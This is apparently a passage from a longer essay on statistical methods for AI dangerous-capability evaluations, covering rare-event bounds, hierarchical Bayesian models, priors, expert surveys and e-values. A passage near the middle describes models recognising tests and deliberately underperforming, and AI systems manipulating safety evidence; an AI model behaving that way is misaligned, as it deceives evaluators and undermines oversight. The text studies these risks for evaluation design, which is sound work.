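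AI evaluators can run many copies of a model at once, but showing that successes are rare enough can still be very expensive. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 1 in 19,500, and showing this takes about 58,400 attempts without a success. At $168 per attempt, that would cost nearly $10 million for one task. Showing with the same confidence that the success rate per attempt is below 1% would cost about $50,000.

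Kaur calculates a general limit for a test of up to 100,000 independent prompts. An evaluator might want a clean result to halve the odds that a model behaves harmfully at a given rate rather than at half that rate. This is possible only if the higher rate is at least about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, even a clean result provides less evidence than she wants. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates.

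Better elicitation can help more than extra prompts. Kaur imagines a testing procedure that elicits the harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one attempt fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A plain benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much, if dangerous models produce the behaviour on 0.1% of prompts. A procedure that succeeds equally often on safe and dangerous models provides no evidence, however high its success rate. The evaluator therefore needs to test the procedure on a known safe model as well as a positive control.

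She can also combine the test with other evidence through a prior, but the earlier example with 300 failures showed how much the shape of a prior can matter. With a *conservative prior*, she states only what she can defend. She might say that, given the model's training and the results of weaker models, she is 90% sure its success rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and say nothing about the other 10%. The calculation then distributes her uncertainty in the way least favourable to the conclusion she wants to reach.

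Suppose that conclusion is "the rate is at most 0.1%". In the worst case, the 90% all sits at 1 in 100,000 and the 10% all sits just above 0.1%, where it is hardest to rule out. After *n* failures, her confidence in the conclusion is at least

0.9 × 0.99999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.99999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*).

This reaches 95% after about 755 attempts. She would need about 2,995 without a prior, and about 2,970 if she had started only 50% sure. The saving therefore comes entirely from her initial 90%, which she has to justify with evidence from outside the test.

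## Prior evidence, expert judgement and uncertainty that cannot be quantified

Evidence from outside a test is most valuable when the test is small. A single attempt at a difficult task can cost hundreds of dollars in computing, so evaluators may have only a handful of results for each task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian method for such cases, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute. It lets an evaluator use results from related tasks to improve her estimate for one task, and include what she knows about earlier models.

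### Attempts, tasks and task families

Suppose an evaluator gives a model five attempts at each of 20 hacking tasks. Ten tasks involve websites and ten involve passwords. If she analyses every task separately, five failures on one task give an estimate of 0% based on very little evidence. If she lumps all 100 attempts together, she ignores the differences between tasks. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between the two. A simplified version of the one HiBayES uses for agents has three levels:

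1. **Attempts.** If the model's success rate on a task is θ, its number of successes in *n* attempts follows a binomial distribution, as in the earlier examples.
2. **Tasks.** The success rates within a family vary around the family's average, *p*, and follow a Beta(*p*φ, (1 − *p*)φ) distribution. The larger φ is, the more alike the tasks are.
3. **Families.** The values of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for the different families follow a normal distribution around an overall mean. The logarithm keeps *p* between 0 and 1.

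The evaluator chooses priors for the overall mean, the spread between families and φ, and the software estimates everything together. If we take *p* and φ as known, the estimate for a single task is simple:

estimated success rate = (successes + *p*φ) / (*n* + φ).

The rest of the family therefore counts as φ extra attempts, of which a share *p* succeeded. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. If *p* is 20% and φ is 10, five failures give an estimate of 2/15, or 13%. Fifty failures give 2/60, or 3%, because the evaluator now has much more data on the task itself. If φ were only 0.5, five failures would give 2%, because the tasks would have little in common and the other results would hardly affect the estimate.

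Agents' results are often like the last case. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, and found that on most tasks a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results better than one that didn't. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, also found more variation than a plain binomial model predicts, both on a mathematics test and on a test of agents.

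Evaluators don't always know which tasks belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray use software to group prompts by similarity, then fit a hierarchical model to the groups. On tests of how well models resist attacks, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

Partial pooling can also pull estimates too close together. Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on coding and reasoning, using a prior that gave a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains was below about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, or five percentage points if the average is 50%. The scores were 47% and 84%. With more than 8,000 answers, the data outweighed the prior. With ten answers in each domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way to their shared average. Pooling this strong might lead an evaluator to overlook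 a model's one dangerous skill.

Evaluators can account for the nesting of attempts within tasks without using Bayesian methods. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two resampling methods for this. Applied to AI tasks, a *cluster bootstrap* repeatedly draws a random set of tasks and keeps all the attempts at each, while a *hierarchical bootstrap* also redraws the attempts. In simulations for *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), 95% intervals built by resampling only the attempts contained the true score 17% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals built by resampling every level. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly separate the randomness between attempts from the differences between tasks.

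The HiBayES team compared four methods for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026). Their paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, covers question-answering tests and a test of agents:

| Method | Takes account of nesting? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence interval | No | Biased estimates; may show differences between models that aren't real |
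| Bootstrap of individual questions | No | The same |
| Cluster bootstrap | Yes | Estimates changed substantially with the amount of data |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Yes | Less biased on question-answering; most stable on agent tasks |

The Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's. This stability is useful when data are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a prior makes estimates more stable whether or not it is right.

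In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equivalently if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule could mislead a safety evaluator. Suppose one model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and another in 2 of 5. With uniform priors, the intervals run from 22% to 40% and from 12% to 78%, so by this rule the models are equivalent, even though the second test was too small to show much. The evaluator should instead set a margin and calculate the posterior probability that the difference between the models' success rates is within it.

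### How much should an earlier model count?

A posterior probability is more helpful than a pass or fail when a score is near the threshold. Luettgau and colleagues ask why a score of 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. With a uniform prior, 24 successes in 100 trials give about a 44% probability that the true rate is above 25%, and 26 successes give about 62%. An official can weigh those probabilities against the consequences of each error, but the probabilities depend on the prior.

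The model that succeeded in 2 of 50 hacking attempts shows how much. Suppose that the developer's previous model had succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts at the same task. The evaluator could use those 8 successes and 32 failures as a Beta(8, 32) prior, or give them less weight:

| Prior | Weight given to the previous model | Probability that the rate is at least 10% | Treat as dangerous if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
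|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | None | 0.10 | 8.6 |
| Beta(2, 8) | A quarter | 0.15 | 5.8 |
| Beta(4, 16) | Half | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Beta(8, 32) | Full | 0.60 | 0.7 |

Even a small technical choice can change the result. If she had started with a uniform prior and then added the previous model's results in full, the last probability would have been 0.70.

Luettgau and colleagues defend priors by arguing that evaluators know something about a new model from its developer's earlier ones, and that other researchers can criticise a prior once it is written down. They also recommend a *prior predictive check*, in which the evaluator works out what results her prior would lead her to expect. A uniform prior fails this check for a hard hacking task, because it makes 45 successes in 50 attempts just as likely as 2.

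A doctor can have the reliable prior that Gigerenzer requires because her patient comes from much the same population as the people surveyed. But an AI developer builds each new model to be better than the last. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed 12 times on AISI's Zero Energy network, an evaluator who gave those failures full weight in her prior would have estimated GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at 50%, even after it succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With a uniform prior instead, she would have estimated 93%.

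The previous model's results are a doubtful guide in the hacking example too. Fisher's exact test gives a p value of about 0.02 for the difference between the old model's 8 successes in 40 attempts and the new model's 2 in 50, so the two probably don't have the same success rate under the test conditions. The evaluator should find out why the newer model did worse. If it refused some of the attempts, or her prompts suited the old model better, its true success rate could be closer to 20% than to 4%. The old result, though a poor prior, would then be a useful warning that the new test understates the danger.

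She would do better with a record of many pairs of successive models on the same test, showing how much success rates usually change from one model to the next. Even then, the record would be reliable only if the change to the next model were typical. Automated tests could supply such a record, but uplift trials are too rare. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a shorter summary of the method, suggests that automated tests might one day be used to predict the results of uplift trials. To check such predictions, evaluators would need both kinds of result for a good number of models.

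### Chains of estimates

Some dangers depend on much more than an AI model's success rate. The damage that AI adds to phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords, also depends on the victims and their employers' defences. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that many developers' cyber thresholds are based only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, and proposed using *Bayesian networks* instead.

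A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to their effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes, and multiplying along the arrows gives the probability of the final outcome. In an invented example, a criminal writes a convincing message 50% of the time without AI and 90% of the time with it. An employee gives away her password 10% of the time if the message is convincing and 2% if it isn't. The company's defences then fail to stop the intruder 30% of the time. The chance of a break-in per message is

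- without AI: (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) × 0.3 = 1.8%;
- with AI: (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02) × 0.3 = 2.8%.

If AI also lets the criminal send ten times as many messages, the expected number of break-ins rises about fifteenfold. A test of how well the model writes would miss most of that increase.

An evaluator can use different evidence for each arrow, such as a writing test for the first and a company's phishing drills for the second. She can also see which estimate affects the result most. But if the probabilities in the tables are wrong, the result will be wrong too. If the defences really fail 60% of the time, the risk is twice as high as she calculated. Thresholds derived from expected harm have the same weakness. The tables can also become very large, since a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities unless she simplifies it.

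The network also leaves out any route to harm that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A network drawn up in January 2025 could easily have lacked an arrow for attacks run mostly by AI. Jackson and colleagues want evaluators to keep updating their networks and don't propose a definitive threshold.

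### Asking the experts

When there are no data from which to estimate probabilities, experts have to supply them, and they often disagree. If three experts put the chance of an attack at 1%, 5% and 30%, the average is 12% but the median is 5%. The best evidence for trusting an expert is that she is *calibrated*, meaning that events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. An expert on AI-assisted pandemics can't check her calibration against daily outcomes, as a weather forecaster can.

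Anthropic relied on staff opinion when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company surveyed 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses that evidence from outside the company. The crucial survey question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

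Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the end, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, and one never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's wording, which referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", could also have biased it. METR also doubted that the employees were calibrated, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work.

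METR rated the small sample a minor problem and the coarse answers a significant one, which seems right. Surveying 1,600 employees would measure staff opinion much more precisely but give Anthropic no better idea of whether the staff were correct. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or allowing any percentage. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

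Anthropic (2026) said in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it rewrote its safety policy. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still contains capability thresholds but no longer ties them to a series of fixed safety levels. Anthropic now recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It also publishes a report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

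Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Even its doubling criterion for AI research requires judgement, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

An overall assessment suits this mixture of evidence better than a single cut-off would. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, two developers can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether an argument is strong. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects developers to revise a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.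 Revising it may be sensible in a particular case, but a threshold that is changed after the results are known no longer limits errors.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Gigerenzer and Marewski would say that Bayes's rule does not properly apply to many of these judgements. They use the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between *risk* and *uncertainty*. Risk covers cases where people can reliably measure the probabilities, either from frequencies or from the physical design of something like a die. An example is the chance that a test of known accuracy gives a false alarm. Uncertainty covers all other cases, such as the chance that a new model will help someone start a pandemic.

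Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, drew a similar boundary. He limited his theory to "small worlds", in which people know all the alternatives, consequences and probabilities. He thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply it more widely, and gave planning a picnic as an example of a problem too complicated for it. By that standard, the decision to release an AI model to millions of people also falls outside the theory.

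Under uncertainty, Gigerenzer and Marewski recommend simple rules, which they say can predict better than complex methods. A complex method has to estimate more quantities, and with a small sample, the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of a more realistic model. They cite the 2008 financial crisis, which banks' and regulators' probability models failed to predict. In August 2026, OpenAI followed a simple rule of this kind, which required no prior or Bayesian network, when it restricted work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical.

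A Bayesian can reply that a simple rule still relies on probabilities but leaves them unstated. Suppose an official thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. If she approves a release, she is acting as if the probability of danger were below 1 in 101, whether or not she states a number. Dennis Lindley therefore thought subjective probability could handle even nuclear accidents.

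A Bayesian who doesn't know the right prior can also try several. In the table of four priors, an evaluator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should treat the model as dangerous whichever prior she uses, so she doesn't need to settle how much the previous model should count. If she considers a miss only three times as bad, the verdict changes when the previous model's weight goes from a quarter to a half, so she should look for more evidence or be open that the verdict depends on the prior.

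This answer works well when the possibilities are known and only their probabilities are in doubt, but less well for dangers that nobody has imagined. An evaluator can assign a 5% probability to "something I haven't thought of", but she can't update it because she can't calculate how likely her test results would be if it were true. The evidence for simple rules is also limited, because researchers need many past cases to show that a rule predicts well, and there are no past cases of AI-caused catastrophe. A simple rule that treats doubtful models as dangerous makes sense mainly because missing a dangerous one would do so much harm, which a Bayesian would also take into account.

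### Errors that more attempts don't reduce

All the methods so far measure how far a result might differ from the truth through bad luck. A test can also be wrong in the same direction every time. For a success rate *p* measured in *n* independent attempts, the average squared error is

bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

More attempts shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

*Weak elicitation* makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought the effect was probably small. A Bayesian can include this kind of error in her calculation. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her test brought out only half the success rate a skilled attacker would achieve. For the model with 2 successes in 50, the probability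 that an attacker would succeed at least 10% of the time then rises from 0.10 to 0.23. But the 30% and the "half" are her judgements, and she couldn't check them by running another 1,000 attempts with the same prompts. She would need better prompts or a positive control.

*Contamination* has the opposite effect. If a model saw the test questions and answers during training, it can repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Suppose its true success rate is 40%, but it has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions. It will score about 58%. With 100 questions, a 95% interval runs from 48% to 68% and excludes the true rate. With 10,000 questions, the interval runs from 57% to 59%, so a larger test doesn't correct the error. The evaluator needs new questions that the model can't have seen.

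A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for instance by deliberately doing badly. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and a researcher read the suspicious ones. If the new model had underperformed on purpose in 0.5% of the tests, the sample would have contained about five examples. But a larger sample would not have revealed underperformance too subtle for the older model to notice.

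Anthropic anticipates in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence as well as their own test results. It therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. Evaluators would need at least some records and graders that the model could not have influenced.

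## The case for one framework across all risks

Doubtful priors, weak prompts and disagreements among experts all leave an evaluator uncertain. Dennis Lindley thought there was only one sound way to handle any kind of uncertainty, and it relied on priors. Other statisticians and philosophers also want a single framework, but would base it on tests or bets instead.

### Coherence

In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) measures uncertainty by comparing it to drawing a ball at random from an urn. If an evaluator is as uncertain that a model is dangerous as she is that the ball will be red when 10 of the 100 balls are red, her uncertainty is 10%. Proportions of balls add and multiply according to fixed rules, so her uncertainties must follow the same rules, which makes them probabilities.

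Bets lead to the same conclusion. Suppose she would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the model is dangerous, and $80 for one worth $100 if it isn't. Someone can sell her both for $110, and she will lose $10 either way. Lindley credits Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage with a third route, which starts from rules for sensible choice. One is the "sure-thing" principle: if she would restrict the model knowing it was dangerous, and would also restrict it knowing it was harmless, she should restrict it without knowing which it is. Lindley (1977) explains in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision* that such rules together imply that she should update by Bayes's rule and choose the action with the best expected result.

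On this view, evaluators should use the same method for every risk and change only the numbers they put into it. Suppose a model succeeds once in 50 attempts at a hacking task and once in 50 at a biology task, and that a harmless model would succeed 1% of the time at either and a dangerous one 10%. The likelihood ratio of dangerous to harmless is 0.094 for both tasks. For hacking, the evaluator starts with even odds that the model is dangerous and considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm. Since 0.094 × 1 × 5 = 0.47, which is below 1, she should clear the model. For biology, she starts with odds of only 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous but considers a miss a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. Since 0.094 × 1/9 × 1,000 = 10.4, which is above 1, she should treat the model as dangerous.

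Lindley and Savage also developed an argument in 1955 that poses a problem for anyone who uses a fixed error level. A consistent evaluator should always trade misses against false alarms at the same rate, but a fixed error level makes that rate change with the length of the test, even when her view of the danger stays the same. The lowest threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% is 3 successes in 50 attempts and 6 in 200. At even odds, the first threshold makes sense only if she thinks a miss is less bad than a false alarm, and the second only if she thinks it is at least 107 times as bad.

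Lindley also objected that error rates depend on results nobody observed. Suppose the model's second success comes on the fiftieth attempt. If the evaluator had planned to make 50 attempts, the p value for a true rate of 10% is 0.112, so she can't rule that rate out. If she had planned to stop at the second success, the p value is the chance of needing at least 50 attempts, which is 0.037, so she can rule it out. The likelihood ratio is 1.03 under either plan.

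Defenders of the toolbox view reply that an evaluator's judgements can be coherent with one another without being accurate. The statistician John Nelder, quoted in *Philosophy of Statistics* (2012), told Lindley that "we can be coherent and wrong". Two evaluators may both be coherent even if one starts with a 1% chance of danger and the other with 60%. Lindley knew that uncertainty could be hard to measure, but compared it to the distance to the moon, which exists even for people who don't know how to measure it. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because astronomers using different methods arrive at the same distance, while evaluators have no prospect of similar agreement about the first model of its kind.

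Bayesian statistics does not supply one procedure in practice either. Gigerenzer and Marewski also warn against using Bayes's rule automatically, and they cite the mathematician I. J. Good's count of 46,656 varieties of Bayesian. They add that many courts resist Bayes's rule because any prior probability of guilt above zero seems to conflict with the presumption of innocence. A regulator who has to justify a decision to a hostile company may have similar trouble defending a prior.

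Lindley was right about decisions, though. An institute that uses different tests for different risks can use his argument to check them by working out what trade-off between misses and false alarms each test implies. If its hacking test implies that a miss is half as bad as a false alarm and its biology test implies that a miss is 500 times as bad, the institute should be able to explain the difference.

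### One theory of testing

Erich Lehmann wanted to unite only Fisher's tests with Neyman and Pearson's. In *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (1993), he argued that the bitterness of the dispute had made the two approaches look more incompatible than they are. A researcher can report the exact p value, as Fisher wanted, and also say whether it meets a stated significance level. She can calculate power, which Fisher refused to do, and use his idea of *conditioning*, which means judging a result by the experiment she actually ran rather than by an average over experiments she might have run.

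This last idea can conflict with power. Lehmann uses an example from David Cox, in which a coin toss decides how precise a measurement will be. For an AI evaluator, the coin might decide whether she gets computing time for 50 attempts or 200. Suppose she flags a model as dangerous if it succeeds at least 2 times in the short test or 8 times in the long one. Her false-alarm rates are 8.9% and 0.1%, which average 4.5%, and she misses 1.7% of dangerous models overall. If she instead keeps the false-alarm rate of each test below 5%, with thresholds of 3 and 6, she misses 5.6%.

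So the first rule is better over a long series of models. But a developer whose model has just failed the short test is unlikely to accept 4.5% as the false-alarm rate, because everyone knows how the coin landed. Lehmann would favour the average where only the long run matters, as in factory inspection, and the separate rates where a scientist wants to know what one experiment showed. Even in simple cases like this, he wrote, "no universal answer is possible", because the choice depends on context that a general theory can't easily capture.

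Lehmann's single theory still requires someone to look at the problem and decide which repetitions are relevant, which is much of what Gigerenzer wants. It also leaves out Bayesian inference, which Lehmann set aside because it rests on stronger assumptions.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes that, whatever the kind of evidence, a claim is warranted only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Mayo (2018), in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, builds on Karl Popper's view that scientists learn by trying hard to refute their conjectures. She treats a tool's error probabilities as properties that describe how capable it is of uncovering mistakes.

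We can apply this to the model that succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts, starting with the claim that its true rate is below 10%. A model with a rate of exactly 10% would have had an 89% chance of succeeding more than twice, so the test had a good chance of exposing the claim if it were false. The corresponding figure is 99% for "below 15%" but only 46% for "below 5%". The evaluator therefore has decent evidence that the rate is below 10%, excellent evidence that it is below 15%, and almost no evidence that it is below 5%.

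Severity also shows why poor elicitation matters. If the evaluator's prompts bring out only half of what an attacker could achieve, a model with a true rate of 10% will behave in her test like one with a rate of 5%. The test then has a 46% chance of exposing the danger instead of 89%, so she should trust its result much less. This holds whether the task involves malware or pathogens.

*Gigerenzer at the PSA* (Mayo, 2016) presents Mayo's comments from a philosophy of science meeting where she spoke alongside Gigerenzer. She agreed with him about mechanical statistics but wondered what teaching a "toolbox" would amount to, since each school of statistics has several methods and rival interpretations. She found some truth in his old comparison of the three schools to parts of a Freudian mind, with Neyman and Pearson as the strict superego, Fisher as the ego that gets papers published, and Bayes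 as the id that wants to know how probable the hypothesis is. But she considered it a caricature, and thought it was time to stop exaggerating the differences between Fisher and Neyman-Pearson and work out what each tool can do. Critics who say only that any tool is bad when used mechanically overlook that only some tools control errors.

This is a fair criticism of Gigerenzer, whose advice on choosing a tool is brief. But Mayo's standard is mostly a way to judge tools, and a toolbox can include it. In the discussion below her post, she accepts that one can assess the severity of Bayesian methods too. A reader, Michael Lew, pointed out that how stringently someone has tested a claim is a different matter from how strongly she should believe it, and that a person may want to know both. An official deciding on a release does, because she can't tell from the 89% how likely the model is to be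 dangerous. That figure might also be high enough for a model that writes phishing emails but far too low for one that could help start a pandemic.

### Evidence as a bet

The newest candidate for a common framework is the *e-value*, a term statisticians have used only since about 2019. It is the final wealth of a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, under rules that prevent her from making a profit on average if the hypothesis is true. If she ends up with $50, that is evidence against the hypothesis. Formally, an e-value is the value of any statistic that is never negative and whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

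Suppose an evaluator bets against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, meaning that its success rate is at least 10%. Before each attempt she stakes all her money. If the model fails, she gets back $1.10 for each dollar, and if it succeeds, she gets back 10 cents. At a true rate of 10%, she can expect to receive

0.9 × $1.10 + 0.1 × $0.10 = $1.00

for each dollar, so the game is fair. At any higher rate, she can expect to lose. At a rate of 1%, her money will typically grow by about 7% per attempt.

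She can watch her winnings and stop whenever she likes, because choosing when to quit can't make a fair game profitable. If the model is dangerous, the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. She can therefore clear the model as soon as she has $20 and still wrongly clear at most 5% of dangerous models. If every attempt fails, she reaches $20 after 32 attempts. An ordinary test at the 5% level needs 29 failures, but she has to fix that number in advance.

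E-values also make it easy to combine studies. If one institute sees 20 failures and no successes, its e-value is 1.1²⁰, or 6.7. If a second institute then sees 15 failures in new, independent attempts, its e-value is 4.2. Neither is enough alone, but multiplying them gives 28. This combined e-value is valid even if the second institute ran its test only because the first result looked promising.

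P values don't allow this. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical trial of 50 patients that gives a p value of 0.1, after which a hopeful boss pays for 30 more. The usual p value for all 80 is no longer valid, because the size of the trial depended on the early results. Even the original p value is invalid if the boss stops at 50 but would have continued had the result been a little different.

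A low e-value is harder to interpret. Someone who bets too cautiously will stay near $1 even if the null hypothesis is badly wrong, so failing to win is not generally evidence that the null is true. An evaluator who bets against "this model is harmless" and makes no profit has not shown that the model is safe.

### Choosing the error level afterwards

Neyman-Pearson tests require an error level chosen before the data arrive, but officials often find out afterwards what is at stake. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, considers a health official who can do nothing, vaccinate people over 60, vaccinate everyone over 40 or vaccinate the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, the last three actions cost 20, 100 and 500 times the average loss the official will tolerate. It seems natural to take the strongest action for which the p value times the cost stays within the limit. But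 if the vaccine is useless, the average loss is then

(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

times the limit. With more actions to choose from, it can be far worse.

Grünwald's solution is to take the strongest action whose possible loss is at most the e-value times the limit. When the null hypothesis is true, the e-value averages at most 1, so the average loss can't exceed the limit. This holds even if the official learns the available actions or their possible losses only after seeing the data. Grünwald also proves that, under mild conditions, every sensible rule with this guarantee uses an e-value in this way.

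The same losses could apply to releasing an AI model. Suppose that giving a dangerous model to selected testers would cause a loss 20 times the tolerable average, releasing it publicly 100 times, and publishing its weights 500 times. Using the bet above, a developer could give the model to testers after 32 straight failures, release it publicly after 49 and publish its weights after 66. If the developer had planned only the limited release and the model kept failing, the developer could decide on a public release without restarting the tests.

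This freedom has limits. Before seeing the data, the evaluator must choose her bet and the official must choose the tolerable loss. They also can't claim that only 1% of decisions made with an e-value of 100 are wrong, because that would require a prior. In one of Grünwald's standard examples, the confidence intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as usual, so matching the usual precision would take nearly twice as much data. Statisticians have not yet developed good e-values for many common problems.

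E-values could still be a useful common measure of evidence, since likelihood ratios are e-values when the null hypothesis is exact, and any Neyman-Pearson test can be rewritten as one. But someone still has to choose the bet, and a bet that is good at detecting a 10% success rate may be poor at detecting a 2% rate. Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with p values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria. E-values do well but don't meet all the criteria, and Chugg and colleagues don't claim to have found the one right measure of evidence.

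### Picking the test that gives the wanted answer

A regulator may care more about how companies will use their freedom to choose statistical procedures than about the foundations of statistics. Gigerenzer and Marewski supply some of the best evidence for limiting that freedom. They cite a calculation by the psychologist Joseph Simmons and colleagues about a researcher who starts with 10 observations in each of two groups and runs a t test, a standard comparison of averages, each time she adds one more to each group. She can get a false positive 22% of the time, although each test has a false-positive rate of 5%. In a survey of over 2,000 American psychologists, more than half admitted to having checked whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

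False positives become more common with more checks. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with 100 checks each and found false positives in 37.6% of the studies. When they used an e-value procedure on the same design, the rate was 2.2%.

A developer running a safety evaluation would be tempted to stop when the model looks safe. Suppose it tests after every attempt whether it can rule out a 10% success rate, stops as soon as the p value falls below 0.05, and gives up after 100 attempts. A model whose true rate is exactly 10% will be cleared about 11% of the time, more than twice the 5% that the threshold implies. Mayo quotes the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented data. The committee listed repeating an experiment "until it works as desired" among violations of a fundamental rule of research, and stopping a test when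 the result is favorable does much the same thing.

Defenders of the toolbox would reply that the choice of tool can be fixed in advance. Patra and Jha, for example, would have a researcher choose a method based on what she wants to claim and how she will collect and check the data. She would need an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible, and a method designed for repeated checks if she will check the results every week. A regulator could write similar rules for each type of problem, which would leave a developer with no more freedom than a single universal test would.

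Requiring the developer to *preregister* its plan, meaning to lodge it with an outsider before testing, would also help. Some psychology journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which the first hypothesis was confirmed in 44% of these Registered Reports, against 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that flexible analysis and selective publication matter a great deal. A developer could still preregister a weak test, so someone has to judge the plan.

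### Comparing developers

If one developer reports a p value and another a posterior probability, it is hard to tell whose model is more dangerous. Even if both models succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts, one developer could report a success rate "not significantly above 1%", while the other could report a 90% chance that its model's success rate was below the danger threshold of 10%.

Requiring both companies to use the same test would solve this, but so would requiring them to publish the raw counts. A regulator who has the number of attempts and successes on each task can calculate any of the usual statistics herself. She also needs the stopping rule, because changing that alone moved the p value from 0.112 to 0.037 in an example like Lindley's. She needs the prompts and computing budget too, because without them the results would not be comparable even if every developer used the same test.

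Publishing several analyses together also makes it harder to hide an unfavorable one. If the verdict is the same under a reversed test, an e-value and two different priors, the choice of method hardly matters. If the verdict changes, readers can see which assumption is responsible. But the developer must say beforehand which analysis will determine the verdict, because otherwise the developer gets several chances to pass.

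### Many tests across many risks

If a developer runs five independent tests in each of ten subject areas, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless model will fail at least one test 92% of the time.

The traditional remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the error rate by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.1%. This is dangerous in a safety evaluation. On the 50-attempt hacking task, the threshold would rise from 3 successes to 5, and the chance of missing a dangerous model would rise from 11% to 43%. The developer could make its hacking test less sensitive just by adding more biology tests.

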